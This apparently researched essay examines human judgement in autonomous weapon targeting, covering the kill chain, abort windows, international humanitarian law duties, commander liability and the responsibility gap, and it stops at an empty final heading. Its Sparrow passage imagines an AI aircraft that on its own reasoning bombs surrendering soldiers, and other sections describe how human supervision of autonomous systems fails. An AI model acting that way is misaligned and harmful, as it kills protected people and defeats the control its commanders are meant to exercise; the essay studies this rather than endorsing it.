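# Human judgement in lethal autonomous targeting, and whether a wrong strike can be corrected

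## How autonomous targeting works and when a mistake can still be stopped

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human operator carrying out those steps. Mines do this crudely, as do some of the guns that defend warships against incoming missiles. Newer examples include loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors detect a target. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that governments and experts still dispute which weapons belong in this category. The dispute reflects broader questions about how much human judgement a decision to kill requires and what anyone can do when that decision is wrong.

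Most automated decisions can be corrected afterwards. When a lender in the European Union uses automated processing to assess a borrower, the borrower has a right to human intervention, according to the European Parliament's summary of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. The clause, which the legal website Lawplayer reproduces, entitles the borrower to an explanation, a chance to give their view, and a review of the decision. A lender that finds a mistake can then grant the loan. If a missile kills someone by mistake, an inquiry may explain the death, and a court may punish someone or compensate the family, but any protection for the victim has to work before impact.

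The usual reason for wanting a human involved in lethal decisions is that a person can correct mistakes. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that human oversight can do this in settings such as traffic management, where errors are visible and officials can revisit a decision. It works less well in a crisis, when people have to decide quickly on incomplete information. In an attack, its effectiveness depends a good deal on when the person becomes involved.

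### The stages of an attack

Militaries often call the sequence of an attack the "kill chain". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a surveillance drone finds a truck that may be carrying a rocket launcher. Staff then "fix" the truck by turning more sensors on it to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. If the sensors lose the truck during tracking, for example when it passes under a bridge, staff may have to identify it again, because the truck that comes out may be a different one.

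Selection and approval come in the "target" step, which can take the longest. Staff choose a weapon, estimate the damage to the surroundings, check the list of places they may not strike, and obtain permission to attack. They also check the attack against international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its principles recur throughout this subject:

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
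- **Proportionality:** attackers may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions:** attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target.

In the "engage" step, staff confirm that the truck is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator, who launches it. Damage assessment follows impact, during which sensors record the result and commanders consider whether to strike again.

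For planned missions, the Air Force generally begins detailed planning 72 hours before a day's operations start. When a target turns up unexpectedly, staff may have to complete the same steps in minutes. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) recounts that someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003. Commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target. That left about twelve minutes after the re-routing in which anyone could have reconsidered. US troops captured Saddam alive that December, so the sighting was either wrong or out of date by the time the bombs fell. The Air Force accepts that a compressed timeline raises the risk, because staff have less time to coordinate and may have to use a poorly suited munition.

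Software can already help at nearly every stage of targeting. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describe programs that nominate targets, suggest munitions, track targets and estimate damage after a strike. They judge the use of AI to be more an aspiration than a practice only in setting a targeting campaign's overall goals. Speed is much of the attraction. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *What is the kill chain*, uses the same six-step sequence to explain why the country invests heavily in AI for collecting and processing data.

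An autonomous weapon covers fewer stages because it is used only when a force carries out the attack, but it reverses the order of identification and approval. In the example above, staff identified one truck and then approved an attack on it. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon first approves attacks on a type of target within an area. The weapon's sensors later detect and identify a particular truck, and nobody approves the attack on that specific truck.

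### From piloted drones to autonomous weapons

Several other systems resemble autonomous weapons but are not the same. A remotely piloted drone has no crew on board, but an operator watches through its sensors and authorises each attack. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* takes current drone operations as the model for a rule that would require such authorisation everywhere. The essay acknowledges that the rule would give up the delegation that makes autonomy attractive.

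An AI decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. One example is Lavender, an Israeli database that scores individuals on factors such as their phone and messaging patterns and how often they move house. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes it using journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Blanchard and Bruun call the risk from such software indirect. If it marks a civilian as a combatant, harm follows only when someone believes the output and acts on it. In an autonomous weapon, the same misidentification leads directly to an attack unless something interrupts it.

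If an operator picks out a tank and a homing missile locks on to it, a person has chosen the target, even though the missile steers itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) therefore excludes such locking-on, along with decision support, from its definition of an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). Other missiles and torpedoes are harder to classify. Crews fire them into an area, where on-board sensors and programming select the specific target (ICRC, 2016). Wood and colleagues give the examples of the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars, and a US anti-ship missile that can pick out one vessel from a group.

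Ukrainian "last mile" modules complete a drone's attack after jamming has cut the link to its operator. Whether that makes the drone an autonomous weapon depends on what it does next. If it continues towards the vehicle the operator had chosen, it behaves like a homing missile, but if its software searches for a vehicle to hit, no person has chosen the target.

According to the ICRC, users of a fully autonomous weapon "do not choose, and likely will not know" which person or object will trigger a strike, or precisely when and where. People do set a target profile in advance, which is the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as marking a target. *Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes for the British non-profit Article 36, describes a gunner who fires a shell at a set of coordinates as applying force to a "where and when", and a weapon with a target profile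 as applying it to a "what".

A weapon's target profile, the set of conditions that trigger it, can match the intended target poorly. A mine meant for soldiers might explode under any weight above 10 kg, including a child's. Raising the threshold to 150 kg, as for an anti-vehicle mine, excludes most people but not buses. A profile based on engine heat has the same problem where civilian and military vehicles share a road. Designers can narrow a profile, but then the weapon may fail to recognise real targets.

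Profiles can be much more elaborate. The developers of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile trained its targeting software on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would make less than ten hours of film, and question whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. The comparison with film is a little unfair, as they concede, because the developers probably chose the frames with care. Still, the number of frames alone is weak evidence of how the missile would perform.

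Armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons more cautiously than the technology allows. The ICRC found that they generally use them only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and nearly always with supervision by an operator who can intervene. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC also sees offensive loitering munitions and the spread of AI into targeting as putting pressure on these limits.

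David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. The same hardware can fall into either category. The crew of a Patriot air-defence battery can switch it from manual mode, in which the operator engages each target, to "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so independently.

### In, on and out of the loop

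People often describe these arrangements by a human's position relative to "the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until someone authorises the attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a supervisor steps in. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises it after activation.

The labels are convenient but less informative than they seem. *Principles into Practice* points out that many people who use them never define which loop they mean. It could be a strategic decision or a task that lasts an instant, and human involvement can change during an operation. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a description of one system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, as the operator prefers. A commentary in War on the Rocks suggests that it may be time to abandon the terms because they falsely imply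 continuous human oversight.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" also leave out how much the human knows and how long the human has to decide. An officer with a few seconds to approve a target that software has nominated, using data the officer has never seen, is in the loop. A ship's crew who switch on a defensive gun in an empty stretch of sea are only on the loop, yet they have much better grounds for expecting that whatever the gun hits will be a missile than the officer has for believing that the nominated target is correct.

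Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, criticises treating the mere presence of an authorising human as the central safeguard. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks militaries to keep the speed and scale of their systems within what users can mentally handle. At the UN talks, a 2024 draft counted weapons that need "only nominal human input" as autonomous, and Article 36 supported that wording in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024).

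Supervising from on the loop is difficult. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* observes that people get bored watching largely autonomous machines and stop paying attention. Many systems also run too fast for anyone to challenge them, and network delays make remote supervision harder. Wood and colleagues expect the burden to grow as pilots begin to direct groups of autonomous aircraft. They argue that in fast combat, commanders may come to see the human as the bottleneck and be tempted to reduce the human's role.

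### Three occasions for correction

People can correct a targeting mistake before launch, during the abort window and, in a limited sense, after impact.

Before launch, staff can check again, choose another weapon or cancel the strike. With an autonomous weapon, this opportunity ends at activation, and the checks made before then matter much more. The ICRC considers that the attack begins at activation because that is the last point at which people can make the necessary assessment, though it acknowledges that views on this differ. The user must therefore be satisfied in advance about every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period of its operation. That seems manageable for a weapon that searches a small patch of ocean for the sonar signature of an enemy submarine, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a weapon that looks for utility trucks near a town,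 where soldiers and fleeing civilians may be driving the same model.

The abort window is the time between the decision to attack and impact in which someone can still call the attack off. The law requires them to do so if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. The window is short for a bomb already in the air, but the crew know when it will close. A loitering weapon may stay up for hours, but its user does not know in advance when it will strike. A supervisor who wants to prevent one particular mistake therefore has only the time between the sensors registering a match and the impact, and the ICRC notes that some autonomous weapons could act too quickly for anyone to intervene.

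Calling off an attack also requires a working link to the weapon. Last-mile autonomy is meant for when that link is missing, so the operator loses the power to abort just as the software takes over. The ICRC wants designers to let users monitor a weapon and deactivate it in time or, where that is impossible, to include a mechanism that automatically destroys or neutralises it. Such a mechanism limits how long a mistake remains possible, but it doesn't protect anyone the sensors pick up before it activates.

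After impact, people can change only later strikes. In the Air Force's sequence, the assessment compares the result with the effect commanders wanted and helps them decide whether to attack again. A crew could destroy the truck in the earlier example, record a success and never learn whether it had carried rockets. A force that does investigate can correct its target list, narrow a target profile or withdraw a weapon from service. But if the weapon can strike several times, a faulty profile may produce a second wrong strike before anyone has examined the first, which strengthens the case for the ICRC's proposed cap on engagements. Wood and colleagues warn that the workings of a drone swarm may be so alien to people that they struggle to revise how they use it next time.

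## What the law of war requires before and during an attack

The main legal safeguards against a mistaken strike appear in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, treats the article's rules on precautions as customary law, which binds all states.

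The article turns the principle of precautions into specific duties. Attackers must verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, refrain from any attack they expect to cause excessive harm, and call off an attack if the facts turn out to be different from what they believed. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit and, if several targets offer a similar military advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least. Several of these duties require only what is feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances. Quéguiner links this flexible wording to the fact that mistakes and misjudgements are inevitable.

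A pilot watching a truck can work through these duties in the minutes before firing. The user of an autonomous weapon has to deal with most of them when activating it, which may be long before it strikes. Jensen mentions a version of the Israeli Harpy that can stay airborne for up to nine hours.

### What a commander can settle at activation

An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. When activating an autonomous weapon, a commander can verify that enemy tanks are operating in the area, that the target profile fits them and that the sensors work in the expected weather, but cannot verify the particular object that the weapon will hit.

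How much this matters depends on the target. The ICRC separates objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, from ordinary objects that become military objectives through their location, purpose or use. Its examples of the second kind include a hotel temporarily housing troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. A tank will almost certainly still be a military objective nine hours later, but the troops may have left the hotel. The ICRC therefore considers it difficult, if not impossible, for users to ensure that an autonomous weapon hits only military objectives unless they restrict it to objects that are military by nature.

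Michael Schmitt, then a professor at the US Naval War College, puts more weight on sensors in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013). He argues that attackers would have to use any available sensor that improved identification, if this was feasible. They might, for example, send a drone ahead to locate enemy forces before releasing the weapon. The law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, which Schmitt takes to mean enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. He believes software could handle such doubt. Designers could give numerical values to sensor readings, so that a child's height lowered the probability that someone was a combatant and a weapon in the hand raised it. Operators would then set the level of doubt at which the system holds fire.

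Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on a difficulty with this idea. The legal terms are vague, perhaps deliberately, so that people can take account of context, but software needs precise labels to learn from. Even if an operator sets a threshold of 90%, somebody still has to decide what counts towards it.

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes target selection as narrowing a pool of candidates in several stages. People can do much of that narrowing before activating the weapon, leaving it only the last step.

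The duty to choose less harmful means is better suited to a decision made at activation, since commanders must compare weapons before launching one. Schmitt concludes that the law forbids an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm without lowering the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. He also argues that an autonomous weapon with better sensors might cause less harm than the alternatives, in which case a ban would put civilians in more danger. The ICRC agrees that commanders must compare weapons, but it does not accept a weapon's speed as an excuse. If another weapon would have let a person intervene, or left time to warn civilians, the commander may have to use that one. Under either view, commanders need credible error rates for both weapons in similar conditions to compare them.

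Proportionality is harder to assess in advance because the expected harm and the military advantage can both change. The harm depends on who is near the target when the weapon strikes, and the advantage depends on how the battle is going. Schmitt notes that destroying a command post in a strike expected to kill five civilians brings a greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat.

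*Out of the Loop* (2013), which Schmitt wrote with Jeffrey Thurnher, proposes that commanders set a limit beforehand on the civilian deaths allowed when a weapon attacks each kind of target. It suggests that one civilian death per enemy tank would generally be reasonable in high-intensity combat. Future software might raise the limit if it detected a concentration of tanks, or a tank heading for the front. If destroying a tank did not justify any civilian deaths at that stage of the war, the commander would not use a weapon whose limit nobody could adjust.

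A preset limit on civilian deaths per strike makes the proportionality calculation possible at activation. But if the limit is one, a weapon capable of six strikes could kill six civilians without exceeding it, and nobody would have considered whether destroying the sixth tank was worth a life. The ICRC wants the user to assess the advantage of each strike separately unless the strikes belong to a larger attack, such as the use of loitering weapons to destroy several radars in the same air-defence system.

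Commanders cannot fulfil the duty to cancel or suspend an attack when they activate a weapon, because the duty concerns what comes to light afterwards. Article 57(2)(b) applies when it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm. The ICRC infers that instructions given in advance can never be sufficient precautions on their own. Jensen, who rejects any general requirement of human judgement, still says that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel an attack, whether the evidence comes from outside or from its own sensors.

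Jensen quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace weapons that nobody can recall back to the catapult and the thrown rock. A gunner who learns of a mistake while the shell is in flight has not broken the duty to cancel, because there is no feasible way to stop the shell. The same is true for a loitering weapon that has lost its link, but if the commander could have used a recallable weapon instead, the breach may lie in the original choice of weapon.

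### A bus that returns with civilians

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries military personnel for a time and then returns to civilian use before an autonomous weapon strikes it. Suppose such a bus is taking soldiers to the front at 2 p.m., when a commander activates a loitering weapon that will attack any bus of that model on that road. At 2.30 the soldiers get off and families fleeing a nearby village get on. At 3 p.m. the weapon hits the bus on its way back.

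At 2 p.m. the bus was a military objective because of how it was being used, and a pilot could lawfully have attacked it if the expected civilian harm was not excessive. By 3 p.m. it was a civilian object, and attacking it would have been unlawful whatever the military advantage.

The ICRC's requirement to judge every possible strike in advance covers reasonably foreseeable changes. The return of a bus from the front is easy to foresee, and on this timetable the target profile would be wrong half the time. Schmitt and Thurnher would probably condemn this attack too. They would ask whether the decision to use the weapon there was reasonable, and they regard that decision as less reasonable the longer the weapon operates after a human last programmed it, partly because the pattern of civilian life in an area changes.

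The two readings differ when the return journey is harder to foresee. If reliable intelligence had indicated that all the civilians had left and that the buses stayed at the front overnight, Schmitt and Thurnher could find the commander's decision reasonable and the strike a lawful mistake. The ICRC would be more sceptical of using this kind of weapon against a bus at all, because a bus's legal status depends on how people are using it.

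If an operator watching a video feed at 2.50 sees children on board, the operator must try to stop the strike. If jamming has cut the link, nobody can see the change, and the duty to cancel protects the passengers only if the weapon itself can detect the change.

An armoured personnel carrier in the same position would remain a military objective even with the families inside, so the attacker would have to weigh their deaths against the advantage of destroying it. Restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would protect the people on the bus but might not protect those in the carrier. The ICRC also proposes using such weapons only where no civilians are present, which is meant for situations like the carrier's.

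### Mistaken but lawful attacks

Under the "reasonable commander" test, the legality of an attack depends on what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. Lawyers often trace the test to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose army retreated into northern Norway in 1944. He ordered his troops to devastate the region and forcibly remove its civilians, on the grounds that Soviet troops might advance through it, but they never did.

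According to the judgment, reproduced in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949), Germany had recalled four of Rendulic's best mountain divisions, which cut his army's strength by about half. Soviet forces could pursue him overland by two or three routes or land behind him by sea, and he had only limited information about their intentions. Extreme cold and short days hampered air reconnaissance. The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* recounts that the American judges considered the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time" and decided that his conclusion may have been faulty but was not criminal. They acquitted him on this charge but convicted him of other crimes.

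Later archival research has cast doubt on whether Rendulic believed the destruction was necessary. The principle still applies, although the belief must be reasonable as well as honest. Piątkowski (2013), in *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare*, applies it to commanders who trust intelligence that later proves outdated or false. In Schmitt's example, an attack that kills fifteen civilians is still proportionate if the attacker reasonably expected to kill five and five deaths would not have been excessive. A strike can therefore kill the wrong people without anyone having broken the law. Even if someone did break it, criminal guilt requires further elements, including intent.

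The test becomes harder to apply when the commander has seen only a machine's output. Suppose a screen labels a vehicle a rocket launcher. Commanders must consider information from all the sources reasonably available to them, so if they could have looked at a drone's video or called troops nearby, it was probably unreasonable to rely on the label alone. If they had no other source, whether it was reasonable depends largely on what they knew about the software.

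A commander who knows how accurate targeting software is, but not what traffic is in the area, has little basis for believing any particular alert. Suppose the software recognises 95% of rocket launchers and mistakes 2% of ordinary trucks for launchers. In an area with 10 launchers and 1,000 trucks, it would correctly flag nine or ten launchers and wrongly flag about 20 trucks, so about two in three alerts would be false. With 10 launchers and only 10 trucks, nearly all the alerts would be correct, yet the screen might look identical. The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand or predict is like firing blind, which the law prohibits as an indiscriminate attack.

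Commanders can also make mistakes by disregarding a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, believing that it was descending to attack them. The ship's computers had correctly shown it climbing. Schmitt cites the case as evidence that keeping a person in the loop does not prevent every mistake.

Armed forces already expect people to act on information they cannot check. Jensen borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. Bad weather prevents an F-16 pilot from seeing the target, so the pilot has to trust the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system. But a targeting cell that included a lawyer reviewed the target before the flight, so the pilot is relying partly on other people's judgement. If the cell had merely passed on a target nominated by software, nobody in the chain would have exercised that judgement.

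The Rendulic principle could weaken protection for civilians, because the less commanders know, the easier it is to excuse their mistakes. An army could therefore benefit from leaving them ignorant. The requirement to consider all reasonably available information limits this problem only if investigators ask what the commander could have found out, as well as what was on the screen.

### Surrendering and wounded fighters

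Attackers may not target fighters who are surrendering, or who are defenceless because of wounds or sickness. A commander activating an autonomous weapon cannot verify that a soldier who is a lawful target at that moment will still be one when the weapon strikes, because the soldier may be wounded or try to surrender seconds before.

Countries have not agreed on a single way to surrender. The ICRC lists Belgium and France among the countries that treat a white flag as an offer to surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may look like one lifting a rifle to fire. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently or move towards enemy lines to get medical help.

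The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, and it wants a treaty to ban such attacks. It is particularly concerned about the use of these weapons in large numbers. If a swarm kept striking soldiers who were already out of the fight, the attack might violate the ban on denial of quarter, which means fighting so that there are no survivors.

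For Schmitt, whether an autonomous weapon is lawful depends on the weapon and where a force plans to use it. An anti-personnel weapon meant for cities would be unlawful if it could not distinguish civilians from combatants, but he does not rule out one that could. *Out of the Loop* adds that a machine does not need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until someone shot at it. This would remove much of the doubt about whether that person was hostile.

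That might help identify someone who is fighting, but not someone who has just stopped. A soldier may fire at the machine and then collapse from a wound or throw the rifle away. To comply with the law, the weapon would have to recognise the change, or a supervisor would have to see it in time. The ICRC claims that only humans can reliably interpret such behaviour. This is partly a claim about technology, so better recognition software could weaken it. Until a weapon demonstrates this ability in realistic conditions, the ICRC has the stronger case on attacks against people.

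### Legal reviews before use

Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to examine a weapon much earlier. When a state party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Schmitt regards the duty to review new weapons as customary law that also applies to states outside the protocol, although those states need only complete the review before using the weapon. He notes that Human Rights Watch has suggested that the duty's customary status is disputed.

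There is less agreement on whether states outside the protocol must also review new tactics. This matters because how a force uses an autonomous weapon can change its legal position. Schmitt gives the example of a siege in which several autonomous weapons attack all vehicles entering or leaving a populated area. A review of the individual weapon alone could miss the legal problem.

Reviewers have to separate weapons that are always unlawful from lawful weapons that someone might misuse. A rifle is lawful, though soldiers can use it to murder civilians. By the same reasoning, Schmitt would allow an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise civilians if its range or programming confined it to an area where there were none. The same weapon would fail the review if its developers intended it for city streets.

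The ICRC wants reviewers to be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon works. It considers a system likely to be unlawful in itself if machine learning can change its targeting in unforeseen ways after activation. It also requires a new review whenever a modification affects how a weapon selects or attacks targets. An army that retrained its recognition software every few weeks to keep up with enemy camouflage might need a new review each time.

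Buchan (2026) argues that reviews should also help inform commanders how to use technologies such as AI lawfully. This connects the reviews to the reasonable commander test. If reviewers approve a weapon only for open desert and the army passes that restriction on, a commander who activates it near a town cannot plausibly claim not to have known about the restriction.

Jensen relies heavily on weapons reviews to establish whether an autonomous weapon can distinguish targets, meet the rules on civilian harm and cancel an attack. He acknowledges that states do not always carry out these reviews, although they have a duty to do so. States also review their own weapons and need not publish the results. The ICRC considers reviews essential but not a substitute for international limits.

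### Whether the law already requires human judgement

All these lawyers agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether it requires a human being to make particular judgements.

The ICRC argues that the law requires people to determine whether an attack is lawful and to remain accountable for that judgement, though machines may perform technical tasks. It bases this on Article 57, parts of which address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and on the fact that states and armed groups can act only through people.

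Schmitt and Thurnher find no separate legal requirement for human control. They expect people to keep making the subjective judgements for the foreseeable future, but earlier, when someone programs the weapon and when a commander sends it into battle. The weapon's calculations determine only when it should stop or ask for guidance. Whether the commander acted lawfully depends on practical factors such as how accurately the weapon can assess its surroundings and how quickly those surroundings change.

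The two positions are therefore closer than a reader would expect from their labels. The ICRC and Schmitt and Thurnher would all have a person assess the weapon and the environment before activation, and all consider a long delay dangerous. But the ICRC concludes that this assessment is possible only under strict limits on targets, time and place, while Schmitt and Thurnher prefer to decide case by case.

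Jensen goes further, contending that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, and that future weapons may perform it as well as people or better. He argues that the law should demand the best possible application of the rules rather than the best that humans can manage. But for accountability, he relies on the commanders, planners and reviewers who approve the weapon or send it into battle. His argument is therefore more convincing about selecting individual targets than about deciding to attack, which he still leaves to people.

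States disagree on whether IHL requires human control over selecting and engaging targets. According to Jensen, Germany and Greece have supported the view that it requires some human control, while Britain prefers to look at safeguards throughout a weapon's life. Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel in 2019, saw "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system" but regarded human control as a useful means of complying with the law. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the United States again declined to accept fixed thresholds at the UN talks in March 2026.

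The ICRC has good grounds in Article 57 for insisting that people assess an attack before they launch it. But the article does not explicitly require a person to approve each target, or to do so within a certain time of impact. The ICRC wants new treaty rules, partly because states disagree about which limits existing law already imposes.

Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, warns that relying on the general principles of IHL carries legal risks, and looks to human rights law for a requirement of meaningful human control. *Autonomous control is human control*, an essay on the ICRC's blog, considers arguments from human dignity and from the danger that war becomes politically easier to wage. It suggests that, if those arguments succeed, states might do better to recognise a minimum level of human involvement as a requirement in its own right, even for a weapon that its users can control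 perfectly well.

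## Who can answer for a machine's decision to kill

The law can excuse a commander who reasonably but wrongly believed that a target was military, so some mistaken killings in war have always gone unpunished. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a further problem. A machine that learns may cause harm that nobody could have predicted, and it then seems unfair to blame anyone. He called this the "responsibility gap". The philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 article *Killer Robots* applied the idea to weapons, and much of the later debate responds to it.

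Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that killing them would frighten the rest of the enemy. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial when an AI does it.

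### Sparrow's argument

Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, sets the argument out in numbered premises. At slightly greater length, it runs as follows:

1. An army may kill in war only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. Programmers are not responsible for choices that an autonomous machine makes for itself.
3. The commander who deployed the machine is not responsible for those choices either.
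4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such machines in war.

Sparrow bases the demand for a responsible person on respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill enemies, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". He thinks the families of the dead are also entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. He accepts that wars involve accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible, and he thinks anti-personnel mines have the same fault.

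Programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army takes on that risk by using it. And the more the machine learns from its own experience, the less its choices reflect the programmers' work. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander is a more plausible candidate. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells may land off target, and is responsible when they do. The same reasoning applies to an autonomous weapon if it is merely unpredictable. Sparrow replies that these weapons differ from artillery because they are supposed to choose targets well, which is why armies want them. If the machine really makes the choice, punishing the officer means punishing someone for a decision they did not control.

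Sparrow assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer, and that the suffering must matter morally. A machine could be punished only if we would feel that we had wronged it on learning that it was innocent. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition. One that did would be a moral person, so sending it into battle in place of a human soldier would still put a person at risk.

This leaves a middle ground, which Sparrow illustrates with child soldiers. They make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not fully control them, but they do not understand enough to deserve punishment. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that a weapon could not be in this position, because Sparrow's picture of a machine that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them is incoherent. Child soldiers show that this combination is possible for beings with minds,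 but it is much less clear that it makes sense for software.

Sparrow says that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. A loitering munition that matches shapes to a target profile does not have values or decide to take revenge, so his full argument applies to more independent machines. But he also describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If the pilot destroys an aircraft because the icon was wrong, Sparrow doubts that we can blame the pilot, even though a human made the final decision.

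### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The legal version of the problem arises, whether or not machines can make real choices, because criminal courts look for a guilty state of mind as well as a wrongful act. As Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains, showing that a commander or programmer helped cause a strike is not enough. The prosecutor must also show intent, knowledge or recklessness.

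Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Crootof (2016) notes in *War Torts* that other international courts have also convicted people for recklessness, but not for ordinary negligence. A reckless person knows about a risk and accepts it, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have seen.

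The earlier example shows how these standards differ. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon mistakes 2% of ordinary trucks for rocket launchers, and releases enough of them to strike everything they flag. With 1,000 trucks in the area, the commander should expect about 20 wrongful strikes and can be practically certain of at least one, which looks like knowledge. With ten trucks, the chance of hitting at least one is about 18% if the errors are independent. The commander has then accepted a risk, which might be reckless, but does not know that the weapons will hit a civilian truck. If the manufacturer never disclosed the 2% figure and nothing else suggested a problem, the commander may have acted with neither knowledge nor recklessness.

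Even the commander facing 1,000 trucks might escape conviction. In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) points out that war crimes committed in the conduct of hostilities, such as attacking civilians, have required direct intent. She expects courts to move towards asking which risks the accused could foresee and understand, and to hear more cases about omissions, since people will increasingly supervise attacks rather than carry them out.

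Crootof regards some cases as easy. A programmer who deliberately makes a weapon attack civilians is guilty of a war crime, and so is a commander who recklessly uses a weapon that cannot distinguish targets in a city. The hard case is a naval weapon that sinks a cruise ship although everyone involved acted with reasonable care.

Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. This doctrine, command responsibility, applies to superiors who had effective control over the subordinate and knew, or had reason to know, about the crime. It fits autonomous weapons badly because a machine cannot form the intent needed for a war crime, so there is no subordinate's crime for the commander to prevent. The commander also cannot punish a machine, and may have no time to stop a weapon that reacts faster than people can.

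Deciding what a commander had reason to know is also difficult. Under the case law of the Yugoslavia tribunal, a commander must have received information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put commanders on notice about that robot only, or about every robot with the same programming. The broader answer seems more sensible for software, because weapons running identical code will probably share the same faults, while soldiers from the same unit may behave differently.

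Some lawyers would solve the problem by punishing negligence. Geoffrey Corn proposes "procurement responsibility" for officials who buy a weapon after failing to check it properly. Crootof objects that lethal accidents are so common in war that every commander would become a war criminal, and that courts could hardly punish negligence with one kind of weapon and ignore it with others. But she also notes that the Netherlands and Azerbaijan already allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently, and that US military law punishes soldiers for culpably negligent killings. None of these countries treats all its commanders as criminals, which weakens her first objection. Punishing gross negligence in buying or deploying a weapon therefore seems workable, at least in national courts.

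Prosecutors would still have to find the right person. Bo cites research on aviation, where investigators kept blaming pilots as automated systems took over more of the flying. A supervisor with a few seconds to stop a strike could become a scapegoat in the same way. Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI targeting software. Armies have not settled the question either. A 2026 article in The Cove, an Australian Army website, criticised doctrine for not specifying what standard applies to a soldier who acts on an AI's recommendation.

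### Responsibility for the launch

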